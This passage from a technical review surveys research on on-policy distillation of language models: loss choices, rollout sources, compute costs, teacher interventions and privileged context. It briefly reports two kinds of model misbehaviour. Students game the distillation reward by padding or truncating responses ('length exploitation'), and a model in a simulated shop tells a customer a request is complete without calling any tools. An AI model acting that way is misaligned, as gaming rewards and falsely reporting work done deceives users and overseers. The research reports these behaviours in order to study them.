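| 128 | Student | Reverse KL | 34.5 | 47.9 | 3,500 | 33.4 |
| 4,096 | Teacher | Forward KL | 31.7 | 47.2 | 4,600 | 33.5 |
| 4,096 | Teacher | Reverse KL | 33.4 | 46.5 | 7,800 | 30.4 |
| 4,096 | Student | Forward KL | 35.8 | 50.9 | 4,500 | 34.6 |
| 4,096 | Student | Reverse KL | 36.5 | 48.7 | 8,200 | 29.7 |

Student rollouts raised accuracy by 1.80 points on average, but nearly all of that came from the long runs. With 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose under both losses, by an average of 3.55 points. With 128 tokens, the average gain was only 0.06 points, because student rollouts raised accuracy by 1.7 points under reverse KL but lowered it by 1.6 under forward KL. This fits the theory that errors compound with response length.

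The long-run gain was 4.9 points on GSM8K, 3.8 on MATH500 (500 competition-style problems), 5.5 on AMC 2023 (a high-school competition) and zero on AIME. No student solved more than 3 percent of the AIME problems, so a difference there would have been hard to detect.

Reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL, by 3.7 points in the short runs and 1.2 in the long ones. In long training with reverse KL, however, the student's entropy fell close to zero, so it almost always chose the same next token in a given context. Its pass@k was lower than under forward KL, and its responses ran to the length limit even on grade-school problems. It still got about 70 percent of those problems right, so in most cases it must have reached the answer and then failed to stop.

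Zhao and colleagues conclude that reverse KL makes a student a less reliable starting point for RL, and their results support this on average. RL lowered the accuracy of all four groups trained with reverse KL and raised it for three of the four trained with forward KL. The exception was the forward-KL group with long training on student text. In that group, the student with the 8-billion-parameter teacher fell from 45.7 to 37.3 percent on MATH500 during RL, almost as far as its reverse-KL counterpart.

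RL also nearly erased the advantage of student rollouts. After RL, the long-trained students that had learned from their own text led those that had learned from teacher text by only 0.2 points, and the short-trained students were level. RL trains every student on its own responses, so it may give the teacher-text students the practice they had missed.

The team tried two remedies for the side effects of reverse KL. The first added the two losses together, and a mixture weighted mostly toward forward KL kept nearly all of the accuracy without responses growing far too long. The second started with short responses and lengthened them only while the student's entropy stayed above a threshold. Compared with fixed 4,096-token training, this schedule raised MATH500 accuracy from 47.4 to 61.4 percent with the smaller teacher and from 46.8 to 60.7 percent with the larger one. It gained about 14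 points, while student rollouts had gained 4 on the same test. The fixed-length runs were therefore far from the best this student could do, which weakens any ranking of the four combinations based on them. All the runs also shared one learning rate, so forward KL might have caught up at a higher one.

### When the loss ranking reverses

Results from other experiments differ on which loss is better. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that the best divergence depends on the task. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares the two losses on student rollouts for science questions, using a single seed. Forward KL scored higher at most checkpoints and kept entropy higher at all of them. Piskorz and colleagues, whose study also separates the loss from the rollout source, found no consistent accuracy advantage for either source.

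The clearest case against the usual on-policy recipe comes from teaching a model new facts. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) gave the teacher a document listing 64 keys, each with a random code. The student was the same model without the document, so it could not know the codes. They tested forward and reverse KL on both teacher and student rollouts, with codes of 2 to 128 characters. Reverse KL learned slowly or failed whichever model wrote the text, as the gradient formula predicts, because the student initially gives every correct character a low probability.

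Forward KL fixed that problem, but with student rollouts it still failed on codes longer than a few dozen tokens. Suppose the code is ABCD and the student writes X first. The training targets then follow prefixes that begin with X, so the student isn't trained to continue from A, AB or ABC. It has to learn the first character before it can start learning the second. A teacher rollout contains all the correct prefixes, and training on teacher rollouts worked at every length.

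The same ordering appeared on real documents. Llama-3.1-8B learned the contents of research papers and then answered questions about them, scored by overlap with reference answers. Forward KL on stored teacher text scored 0.442, and conventional on-policy distillation scored 0.390. With Qwen3-8B the scores were 0.409 and 0.302. The math student in the four-way experiment, by contrast, could already solve many of the problems and probably gave most of the right tokens some probability. Training on its own text does little for a student unless it sometimes gets close to the right answer.

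### What fresh rollouts cost

Zhao and colleagues estimated how many trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs) a batch of 32 responses required in their 128-token runs with the smaller teacher.

| Part of one training step | Student rollouts | Stored teacher rollouts and logits |
|---|---|---|
| Student writes the responses | 7.7 | 0 |
| Teacher scores them | 53.1 | 0 |
| Student's own training passes | 23.2 | 23.2 |
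| Total | 84.0 | 23.2 |

An on-policy step takes 3.6 times as much computation as a step on teacher rollouts, mostly because the teacher has to process the student's rollouts. Generating the rollouts accounts for a larger share of running time than of computation. When Zhao and colleagues compared reverse-KL runs at equal computation, runs on teacher rollouts reached 38 to 40 percent on MATH500 within 15,000 to 20,000 TFLOPs, while runs on student rollouts needed substantially more to reach the same score.

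This comparison leaves out the computation the teacher uses to produce its rollouts in the first place. By the same estimates, writing 32 responses takes the teacher about as much computation as reading them. If the student uses each stored response only once, the total is about 76 TFLOPs, against 84 for student rollouts, so the large saving comes only from reusing the stored set. Storage is also a constraint, because the full vocabulary has about 152,000 entries and, at two bytes each, the logits for a thousand 4,096-token responses would take over a terabyte. The equal-computation test also covered only short training, where student rollouts help least.

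Training repeatedly on one stored set of responses can lower accuracy. When Cho and colleagues had the teacher write new responses during training in one version of their document experiment, the Llama student's score rose from 0.442 to 0.515.

### Cheaper student rollouts

Developers can also store student text. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, had the student write one response per prompt before training and reused it throughout. *Lightning OPD* (2026) also stores student rollouts, along with the teacher's scores for them. Training on stored student text is off-policy by the strict definition. Stored student text beat fresh student text in 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs, mostly those in which the two models' predictions differed a great deal at the start. It did worse when the student was a base model whose first responses were poor.

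In two of the pairs, Zhao, Fu and colleagues replaced the stored student text with stored teacher text, and accuracy fell. This suggests that student-written text helps even when it isn't fresh. However, they used a one-token estimate of reverse KL, which is correct only if the student samples the token. This put teacher text at a disadvantage unrelated to its prefixes.

The reported speedup from training on stored rollouts instead of fresh ones is up to 11.4 times, but the fresh responses in that comparison could be four times as long. When both were limited to about 4,000 tokens, training took 11.7 GPU-hours with fresh rollouts and 5.0 with stored ones, a factor of 2.3. With a 14-billion-parameter student and a limit of 16,000 tokens for both, it took 480 GPU-hours with fresh rollouts and 63 with stored ones.

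A compromise is to use each batch of student rollouts for several updates. In *REVO*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the stored prefixes but sample a new next token from the current student at each one, which takes a single pass through the model instead of generating a whole new response. They also give less weight to prefixes that the current student has become less likely to generate. With 50 rounds of rollout generation, their students matched or beat conventional on-policy students trained with 200 rounds.

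Shorter rollouts can reduce training time further. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter students on only the first tenth of the maximum response length. One student's average score on three math competitions fell from 54.8 to 53.3 percent, and its training time fell from 29.7 hours to 5.3. Another student's score rose from 73.0 to 74.1 percent, and its training time fell from 39.6 hours to 5.2. This may not hold for every student-teacher pair. When Zhao, Fu and colleagues cut their stored student rollouts to the first quarter and kept the total number of tokens the same, the student learned more slowly and its final accuracy was lower.

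### Reusing the teacher's own training data

Distillation can also avoid generating new teacher text if the teacher was trained with RL and its developer kept the responses. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, note that developers normally discard these responses and then generate new ones with the finished teacher. They saved every response from the RL training of teachers with 4 and 8 billion parameters, along with whether it was correct and its probability under the teacher at the time. They trained five students of 1.2 to 4 billion parameters on this data and, for comparison, trained other students with SFT on correct new responses from the finished teacher.

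Students trained on a randomly picked correct response for each prompt scored 1.95 points below the comparison students in math and 4.44 points below in coding. Many of the saved responses came from early versions of the teacher, which hadn't yet learned the reasoning that the students were supposed to pick up.

Choosing the data carefully closed most of the gap. Tiwari and colleagues first trained the students with SFT on problems that the teacher had always solved. They then used problems that the teacher had sometimes solved to train the students to prefer correct responses over incorrect ones, through direct preference optimization (DPO). In both stages, they picked the responses to which the teacher assigned the highest probability. The resulting students scored 0.37 points below the comparison students in math and 0.89 above them in coding. This method avoided the need for 58.3 million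 teacher-generated tokens in math and 17.6 million in coding.

The comparison students had no DPO stage, so part of the recovery may come from a better training method rather than the old data. Each configuration ran only once, so differences under a point are hard to interpret. The experiment shows how few resources off-policy training can need, but it does not show how that training compares with on-policy distillation, because none of the students trained on their own rollouts.

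One of its side results does concern the student's own distribution. An earlier selection method, GRAPE, picks the correct response to which the student already assigns the highest probability. On the same problems, GRAPE scored 1.05 and 1.23 points higher on MATH500 than selection by the teacher's probabilities for the two math teachers, but it had no advantage in coding. The student must first score every response in the archive, but the teacher doesn't have to generate new ones.

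## How reliable is the teacher's guidance on text the student wrote?

Training on student rollouts removes distribution shift for the student but creates it for the teacher, which must predict the next token after text it would seldom have written. The teacher's own training doesn't ensure that these predictions are good. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) state that the training signal must therefore stay informative on the prefixes the student produces.

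The teacher's guidance can be wrong right after the student makes a mistake. In the frying-pan example, the teacher gave a low probability to the start of the bad reasoning but not to the wrong answer that followed from it. Similarly, after "60 + 48 =", the teacher gives a high probability to "108" because the sum is correct, so the loss at that token trains the student to write the wrong answer to 17 × 6.

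Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested what happens when mistakes dominate the training text. They collected 904 math problems on which a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student failed at least a quarter of the time, and used a 4-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The KL between the two models fell during training, but accuracy didn't improve, and all eight configurations they counted ended less accurate than the untrained student (p = 0.0078).

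The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Most of the eight results come from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Two of the configurations didn't use on-policy distillation, since one trained on a reward without a teacher and the other imitated reference solutions. Three runs of a single configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, and the untrained student scored between 40.0 and 46.7 percent. The same code raised a weaker student's accuracy from 43.6 to 48.2 percent on 1,319 grade-school problems, though that run also used different models and easier problems. The experiment shows that a falling KL doesn't guarantee better answers, but it is only weak evidence that training on failed problems makes a student worse.

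### How drift can feed on itself

Errors in the teacher's guidance matter more if they change what the student writes next. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which this happens. The student writes something the teacher would rarely write, such as a needless repetition. The teacher's probabilities are noisy on such text and penalize the habit too weakly. The updated student therefore keeps repeating the habit, and its next rollouts move further from what the teacher would write.

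To look for this loop, they had the teacher finish two partial responses to the same prompt, one begun by the student and one by the teacher, at several points in training. The two endings became less alike as training went on, most sharply in the least similar tenth of cases, where a similarity score fell by 0.24 from its peak. They also graded the endings with a process reward model, which scores reasoning. By the end of training, the ending that followed the student's text scored clearly lower on about 24 percent of prompts. This supports the idea that some student rollouts become harder for the teacher to recover from, but the test used the teacher's full continuations, while the loss uses only its next-token probabilities.

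To address this, they replace the student's rollouts with text from a third model. In every round, they retrain this model to imitate a blend of the student and the teacher that leans toward the student. They compared this method with ordinary on-policy distillation and with that of Jang and colleagues, which uses a similar blend in the training target but keeps the student's own rollouts. The table gives averages over eight math tests for a 4-billion-parameter student.

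| | Ordinary on-policy | Blend in the target | Blend in the rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a 4,000-token limit (%) | 21.9 | 24.5 | 26.9 |
| Accuracy with a 16,000-token limit (%) | 28.5 | 31.1 | 35.4 |
| Responses that end before the 16,000 limit (%) | 0.6 | 53.3 | 55.1 |
| Tokens up to the first correct answer | 3,870 | 3,550 | 3,750 |
| Tokens after the first correct answer | 12,380 | 170 | 340 |

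The ordinary student almost never stopped generating text. Among its correct responses, 96 percent repeated an answer they had already given, which accounts for nearly all of the extra length. This repetition doesn't explain the ordinary student's lower accuracy, because the grader still accepted those answers and the new method already led by 5 points under the shorter limit. Giving the ordinary student twice as many updates per round raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points. The new method's benefit was much smaller for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, whose accuracy rose from 16.1 to 17.5 percent. The extra model added about 13 percent to training time.

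### Replacing one token

*When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) checks the teacher's guidance more directly, by following it. Starting from 512 math responses by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, it replaces one token in each with the teacher's most probable token and lets the student write the rest. The paper tries both a larger outside teacher and a copy of the student with privileged information, and picks the position either at random or where the KL divergence between teacher and student is largest.

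| Teacher | Position | Wrong answer became right (%) | Right answer became wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Random | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Larger model | Greatest disagreement | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Student with privileged information | Random | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Student with privileged information | Greatest disagreement | 9.0 | 9.6 |

Replacing the student's token with the larger teacher's at the point of greatest disagreement corrected 49 responses and spoiled 50. This result is slightly better than it looks, because a replacement can correct only a wrong response and spoil only a right one. The student solves about 57 percent of held-out problems from the same collection. If it did equally well here, the teacher's token corrected about 22 percent of the wrong responses and spoiled about 17 percent of the right ones. The comparison has no control in which the student keeps its own token and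 rewrites the ending, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the teacher.

A token that helps the teacher solve a problem can make the student less likely to solve it. Suppose a problem has an algebraic solution, which the student completes correctly 20 percent of the time, and a counting solution, which it completes correctly 50 percent of the time. The student chooses algebra in one attempt out of ten, so it succeeds 47 percent of the time overall. The teacher is excellent at algebra and chooses it nine times out of ten. If the student starts choosing algebra that often before it has learned to do it well, its success rate drops to 23 percent.

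Sabbaghi and colleagues express this with the advantage $A(h,a)$ of a token $a$ after a prefix $h$. It is the student's chance of success if it writes $a$ and finishes by itself, minus its chance if it also chooses that token itself. A small forward-KL step moves the student to a blend of the two models, $(\pi_S+\eta\,\pi_T)/(1+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The student's average advantage under its own choices is zero by definition, so only the teacher's part counts:

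$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}[A(h,a)]=\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_T}[A(h,a)]$$

A distillation step at a prefix the student wrote helps there only if the teacher's tokens are, on average, good for this student. They may not be, even if the teacher does better than the student when it writes the whole response.

Their remedy weights each teacher token by its advantage, estimated from ordinary student rollouts and the correctness of their final answers. With the larger teacher, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 32.1 percent under forward-KL distillation to 35.0 percent, but accuracy on a harder competition set stayed at about 16 percent. When an 8-billion-parameter model taught itself with privileged information, accuracy rose from 41.7 to 52.1 percent. The method uses correctness rewards that plain distillation lacks, but the reward alone probably doesn't explain the gain,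 because a baseline that simply adds RL to distillation reached only 25.0 percent with the larger teacher.

### Many small corrections

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the replacement experiment with a control in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?* They call a position a fork if the teacher's and student's most probable tokens differ there. Forks made up 13.9 percent of positions in the rollouts of a 1.7-billion-parameter student. They selected ten problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts and the student in none. At 5,901 forks in the student's 40 failed responses, they tested a teacher token and compared the outcome with 16 fresh student continuations from the same prefix.

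One teacher token raised the success rate from 9.9 to 11.3 percent. The gain was 3.3 points when the teacher wrote 16 tokens, 16.5 points when it wrote 128, and 79.7 points when it wrote the rest of the response. The teacher could repair most of these failures by writing the rest of the response, but correcting only the next token repaired few of them. The selection also favored the teacher, since replacing a token can hardly lower the success rate of a student that always fails.

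The team then made many replacements per response on 200 randomly chosen problems. About 23 replacements at random forks raised accuracy from 28.4 to 36.1 percent, and about 408, covering roughly 90 percent of forks, raised it to 74.5 percent, close to the teacher's 76.9. Choosing forks with a large KL was more efficient, with 24 replacements raising accuracy to 54.3 percent. Even so, the benefit wasn't confined to a few decisive positions, since accuracy rose by about 0.1 points per replacement wherever the team stopped and left the student to finish. Each replacement also makes the text more like the teacher's own, so the teacher makes later corrections on more familiar text than it would in on-policy distillation. On four problems that the student could solve but the teacher couldn't, the number of correct responses fell from 5 to 3 out of 16.

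Distillation passed on only part of this advantage. Li and colleagues trained the same student on its own rollouts for 256 steps, and its accuracy rose from 27.1 to 48.8 percent. On the original text, the trained student agreed with the teacher at 35.5 percent of the old forks, but it also disagreed at new positions, equal in number to 12.9 percent of the old forks.

The student learned least at the forks where the teacher's token would have helped most. When the teacher's token was outside the student's 16 most probable tokens, substituting it for the student's token gained 5.3 points, compared with 1.1 at other forks. Training resolved only 14.6 percent of these forks, compared with 37.0 percent of the others. The loss covered only the student's top 16 tokens, so it did not directly raise the probability of the teacher's token at these forks. Agreement with the teacher was also a poor guide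 to accuracy in other model pairs. A Gemma student came to agree with its teacher at almost a third of the forks, but its accuracy stayed near that of its early checkpoints.

### Mismatched teachers, padding and early stopping

The quality of the guidance also depends on the teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Roles, Pathologies, and Regulations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distilled several teachers into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, one not trained as an assistant. Their most capable teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RL, produced a student that averaged 26.7 percent on seven math tests, while a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, also trained with RL, produced one that averaged 28.1 percent.

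The paper traces the difference to the per-token reward $r$ of reverse KL. With the stronger teacher, the average reward was higher on the student's wrong responses than on its correct ones throughout training, so it favored wrong answers. The paper describes this student as stuck near 2 percent on AIME 2025, but its results table gives 9.4 percent, or 13.5 percent with one of the remedies, so the size of the failure is unclear. With a student that had already been through post-training, the stronger teacher did better on three of four tests, so the problem was the gap between the two models rather than the teacher's strength.

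In some runs the average reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the student's responses had become extremely long or extremely short. Wang and colleagues call this length exploitation. If a wrong solution has 100 tokens with an average reward of −0.5, adding 900 filler tokens with a reward of zero raises the average to −0.05. A student can also raise its average by writing an opening sentence to which the teacher assigns high probability and then stopping before the difficult part.

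This arithmetic explains why the average is a misleading measure of progress, but it doesn't fully explain why students pad. The update credits each token with its own reward, so a filler token gets no reward for diluting the tokens before it. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause. When its base-model student tried to end a response, the end-of-text token had a reward of −22.5, because the teacher strongly preferred a different token. The student gave that other token almost no probability, so it never sampled or learned it. Training discouraged the student's usual way of stopping without teaching it another, so it kept writing and became repetitive. On the repetitive text, its predictions overlapped heavily with the teacher's. The same mismatch could explain why Chen and colleagues' ordinary student, also a base model with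 an instruction-tuned teacher, almost never stopped.

One such token can also disturb the rest of the update, because all positions share the same weights. In a sample of 200 positions, the end-of-text token accounted for 32 percent of the influence that positions had on one another.

Wang and colleagues limit extreme rewards by either clipping them at fixed bounds or compressing them on a log scale. Compression replaces $r$ with $\operatorname{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$, which would turn −22.5 into −3.2. With the smaller teacher, the student's average rose from 28.1 to 28.6 percent with clipping and to 30.4 with compression. With the larger teacher, it rose from 26.7 to 28.1 with clipping and to 26.8 with compression. Both methods weaken harmful updates, but neither teaches the student a token it never samples. Zhang and colleagues instead switch to forward KL at positions where the student gives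 too little probability to the tokens the teacher favors. Compared with the one-token reverse KL, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in math and 2.9 to 3.4 in coding across three student sizes.

### Students that inherit a failure to finish

A teacher can also pass on its own faults. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, into a 2-billion-parameter one. The teacher finished 99 percent of its solutions to chart questions but only 78 percent of its solutions to geometry problems within 1,536 tokens. They compared on-policy distillation with SFT on the teacher solutions that reached the correct answer.

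On charts, on-policy distillation with 300 questions scored 82.6 percent, close to the 84.0 percent that SFT scored with 3,000. On geometry with 900 problems, it scored 40.2 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for SFT. The on-policy student finished 63 percent of its responses, and the SFT student finished 76 percent. Problems that only one of them finished accounted for 6.6 points of the 7.9-point gap. Raising the response limit to 4,096 tokens widened the gap to 10.8 points, because the SFT student finished many more responses and the on-policy student finished few more.

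When the team continued training the SFT student on its own rollouts, its completion rate fell from 76 to 62 percent within 150 steps. To see what the teacher was contributing, they had it take over from the student's unfinished responses. The teacher finished 34 percent of them when it took over at the 256th token and 3 percent when it took over where the student reached the length limit. When it took over at the 256th token of responses that the student had finished, it finished 90 percent. Unfinished responses tend to come from harder problems, which could explain part of this difference. Throughout the unfinished responses, the teacher's probability of stopping stayed below 0.001, so the student was being trained to keep writing.

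Several changes to on-policy training failed to fix this: computing the loss only on finished rollouts, sampling at a lower temperature, using forward KL, and counting every rollout equally regardless of length. Completion stayed between 60 and 64 percent. Filtering the teacher's solutions did work for SFT. A student trained on every teacher solution that reached an answer, right or wrong, finished 74 percent of its responses and scored 47.3 percent, almost as much as the student trained only on correct solutions. On-policy distillation has no equivalent filter, because the teacher only supplies probabilities on text the student has already written. Yang and colleagues suggest training the teacher to reach a conclusion from such text, but have not tested it.

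## Does a student come to depend on the teacher's help during training?

A student depends on the teacher's help if it does well with that help during training and much worse without it. A teacher that only scores a rollout doesn't change the student's text, but some methods give more help. In teacher intervention, the teacher writes part of the rollout, so the student trains on prefixes that contain the teacher's words. In self-distillation with privileged context, the teacher is given a hint or solution before scoring, so its targets reflect information the student doesn't have. After training, the student gets only the prompt, so a fair test has to give it only the prompt too. Accuracy on assisted rollouts measures the two models together, and it can rise while the student alone gets no better.

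### The teacher takes over part of the rollout

Replacing a single token spoiled about as many answers as it corrected in the experiment by Sabbaghi and colleagues, so a useful intervention probably has to be longer. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, let a 4-billion-parameter teacher write varying amounts of a 0.6-billion-parameter student's math responses. They also measured how far the teacher's text departed from what the student would write, which they call off-policy load:

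$$L_{\text{off}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\in T}\Big[\log\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_S(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the length of the response, $T$ is the set of positions the teacher wrote, and $a_t$ is the token the teacher wrote after prefix $s_t$. If the teacher writes 10 of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8 under the teacher and 0.1 under the student, the load is 0.21. The accuracy of the assisted responses and the load both grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount the teacher wrote, so the teacher's first few tokens produced most of the increase in both.

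The team then trained students with different amounts of intervention and a limit of 515 tokens per response. Accuracy peaked at 67.0 percent without intervention, 68.5 percent at an intervention level of 15.6 percent, and 64.5 percent at a level of 31.5 percent. But students with more help kept more of their peak accuracy. The student at the 31.5 percent level kept about 2.25 times as large a share of its peak as the student without help, so the unassisted student must have fallen below about 30 percent by the end of training. Heavy intervention therefore prevented a collapse, which may be specific to such a short limit, but it lowered the student's best accuracy. The 1.5-point gain from moderate intervention is small, and the team reports no repeat runs.

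Wang, Ren and colleagues built a method called MAESTRO on these findings. It compares the two models' next-token probabilities over each paragraph and hands over to the teacher when they differ by more than a threshold. The teacher writes more paragraphs when the difference is larger, and the rollout ends after at most two takeovers. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 47.1 percent on eight math tests after this training, compared with 41.2 percent after conventional on-policy distillation and 45.2 percent after Relay-OPD, an earlier takeover method. The lead over Relay-OPD depended on the values of two weighting parameters. Six other settings gave between 43.4 and 44.6 percent, all below Relay-OPD but above conventional distillation. The results are therefore stronger evidence for some form of teacher intervention than for MAESTRO's particular rule.

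### Repairing an answer and teaching the repair

Chen, Yao and Kong (2026) test this more directly in *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* A bridge is a passage that the teacher writes in the middle of a student's rollout. Their 1.7-billion-parameter student failed 618 of 1,067 math problems. In each failed response, they found the paragraph where the average KL between student and teacher was highest and cut the text there. The teacher then wrote a bridge, with a median length of 81 tokens, and the student finished the response. In the first version, the loss covered only the student's own tokens, so the bridge served only as context.

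They compared this with letting the student rewrite the rest by itself and with placing the bridge elsewhere in the response. The pilot used 384 of the failures for training and 256 other problems for testing. The untrained student solved 44.9 percent of the test problems.

| Text after the cut | Failures repaired before training | Student's gain after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own rewrite | 66 | 6.2 |
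| Bridge, as context only | 91 | 3.1 |
| Bridge at another paragraph, as context only | 71 | 5.9 |
| Bridge, with a loss on the teacher's tokens | 91 | 7.9 |

In the pilot, the teacher repaired more answers than the student did, but training on the teacher's repairs improved the student less than training on its own rewrites. The difference was −3.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from −6.6 to +0.4, so chance could explain it. Adding a reverse-KL loss on the teacher's tokens seemed to close the gap, so Chen, Yao and Kong planned a replication with new training problems, four seeds and 512 test problems. In the replication, the added loss changed accuracy by −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +1.3, and quadrupling its weight made no further difference. The comparison with the student's own rewrites was last in the queue and never ran, so the evidence that the teacher's repairs train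 a worse student still comes only from the pilot.

The replication also varied the length of the bridge. The student repaired 82 of 512 failures without a bridge, 104 with bridges that had a median length of 84 tokens, and 164 with bridges that had a median length of 530 tokens. Although the long bridges helped the student repair more failures, training with them as context raised its accuracy by about as much as training with the short ones (4.5 points versus 4.9).

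These experiments were very small, and each student had only four updates because with eight, over a third of its test responses reached the length limit. The tests also used a 16-bit number format, which rounded about 94 percent of the changed weights back to their starting values. In 32-bit precision, the trained students reached the length limit on 76 to 92 of 128 problems. The results don't rule out a benefit from bridges over longer training.

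A simple calculation shows why continuing from repaired text might teach so little. Suppose a student that has made a mistake notices and repairs it with probability $r$. It then solves the problem with probability $q$ if it made the repair and $b$ if it didn't, so its chance of success alone is

$$r\,q+(1-r)\,b$$

If the teacher always makes the repair and the loss covers only what the student writes next, training raises $q$ but does little for $r$. With $r=0.05$ and $b=0.1$, raising $q$ from 0.6 to 0.9 increases assisted success by 30 points, but the student's success when working alone rises only from 12.5 to 14 percent. In the earlier example, the student writes "60 + 48" for 17 × 6, the teacher adds "wait, 7 × 6 is 42", and the student trains on finishing the sum but not on writing the correction, which it would have to do when working alone.

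A loss on the teacher's tokens trains the repair, but reverse KL has little effect on a token the student almost never writes, such as "wait" at that point. Chen, Yao and Kong also suspect a mismatch between the prefixes used in training and those the student reaches on its own, but they did not measure it.

### Ending on the teacher's text

If the student lacks the ability to repair its own errors, training can focus on that. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OLIVE, a method in which the current student writes the beginning of a response, the teacher continues it, and the loss covers only the teacher's tokens. Because OLIVE uses the SFT loss, it needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose probabilities are not public. The student trains on recovering from a bad position, which it does not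 do when the teacher writes a bridge that is excluded from the loss.

In one training example from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks, the student had to find some animals outdoors. It spent ten turns looking around and trying to "go to outside" or open "outside". The teacher then took over, opened the door to the outside and finished the task in five turns. A recording of the teacher doing the whole task would probably not have shown how to get out of that loop.

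The team trained two Qwen3 students on 9,000 generated puzzles. The student wrote 4,096 tokens, and the teacher then wrote up to 1,024 more. The team tested each student without the teacher on 180 new puzzles, eight times per puzzle.

| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter student (%) | 4-billion-parameter student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 18.1 |
| SFT on teacher rollouts | 5.6 | 19.9 |
| Conventional on-policy distillation | 4.6 | 21.3 |
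| OLIVE | 7.8 | 23.5 |

OLIVE had a larger advantage over conventional on-policy distillation in tasks with many turns. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, OLIVE raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate from 19.4 to 40.0 percent, while conventional on-policy distillation raised it to 22.3 percent. On ScienceWorld, the student succeeded in almost no episodes before training or after conventional on-policy distillation. OLIVE raised its success rate to 7.5 percent, about half the teacher's 15.6 percent.

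These students were tested without the teacher's help, so their gains don't depend on the teacher taking over. It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from the takeover during training, because in the puzzle experiment OLIVE also used a different loss and ten times the learning rate of on-policy distillation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the student's prefix separately on ALFWorld. Every prefix length they tried gave a higher success rate than letting the teacher start, though the rate was lower with fifteen student turns (35.6 percent) than with ten (40.0 percent).

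OLIVE's success seems to conflict with the null result for a loss on bridge tokens. But OLIVE trained on a full pass over thousands of problems, while the bridge-token experiment made four updates. OLIVE's teacher passages were also much longer, and its loss strongly affects tokens the student seldom writes. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

### The teacher knows something the student cannot see

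Privileged context creates a different risk. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), a study of simulated agents, illustrates it with a corridor that has a goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, but the student starts in the middle and sees only nearby squares. The teacher goes left as often as right across runs, so a student that imitates it learns to move left or right at random at each step until it can see an end. In a corridor that extends ten squares each way, with a view of one square, this takes 81 steps on average, while a student that picked one direction and kept to it would see an end in nine.

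Imitation fails here because the student's best match to the teacher is an average over everything the teacher might know. If $z$ is the hidden information and $s$ is what the student sees, the forward-KL optimum is

$$\pi_S(v\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{z\mid s}\big[\pi_T(v\mid s,z)\big]$$

Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the imitation gap, and neither more training nor more parameters removes it. The forward KL that remains at the optimum equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden information, which is 0.69 nats per step in the middle of the corridor. *DemoPSD* (2026), which presents a self-distillation method, describes the effect on training. The student improves quickly at first, while the useful part of the signal dominates. As the student nears the average, the part it can't predict dominates instead and pushes it to memorize which solution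 goes with which prompt. According to *RAIL* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, the student can avoid the gap entirely if it observes enough to determine the teacher's choice.

A math problem differs from the corridor because the problem itself determines the answer, and a student needs only enough ability to work it out. A teacher that has read a solution may favor the line "let $u = x + 1/x$" three steps before the reason for the substitution becomes clear. The student then learns to write the line without learning how to find it. For such cases, Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, borrow a rule from robotics that privileged information helps if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees once deployed. One driving system trained a first agent on the exact layout of the road and then trained a second agent to imitate it from camera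 images, which worked because the images show the layout.

The review also says that a teacher with access to the answer gives lower probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", because it has no need to hesitate. The student learns to drop these words even though it still needs to stop and check its work. In one set of experiments the review cites, privileged context lowered the accuracy of models trained for long reasoning by up to 17 percent in relative terms, but helped ordinary instruction-following models.

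A teacher's success with a hint is also a poor guide to how well the hint will train a student. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), models given the full list of actions for a household task copied it, and 71 to 89 percent of their actions appeared word for word in the hint. In a simulated shop, one model often told the customer that a request was complete when it had not called any of the shop's tools, and it took the order numbers and prices from the hint. A student trained to imitate that behavior would have no hint to copy from.

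### Which kind of context works best?

In *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a frozen copy of the starting model as its teacher, and varied the teacher's input. The student wrote eight responses to each problem. The table gives the KL divergence between teacher and student on two kinds of token, and the student's average accuracy on three math competitions after training. Before this training, the student scored 16.67 percent.

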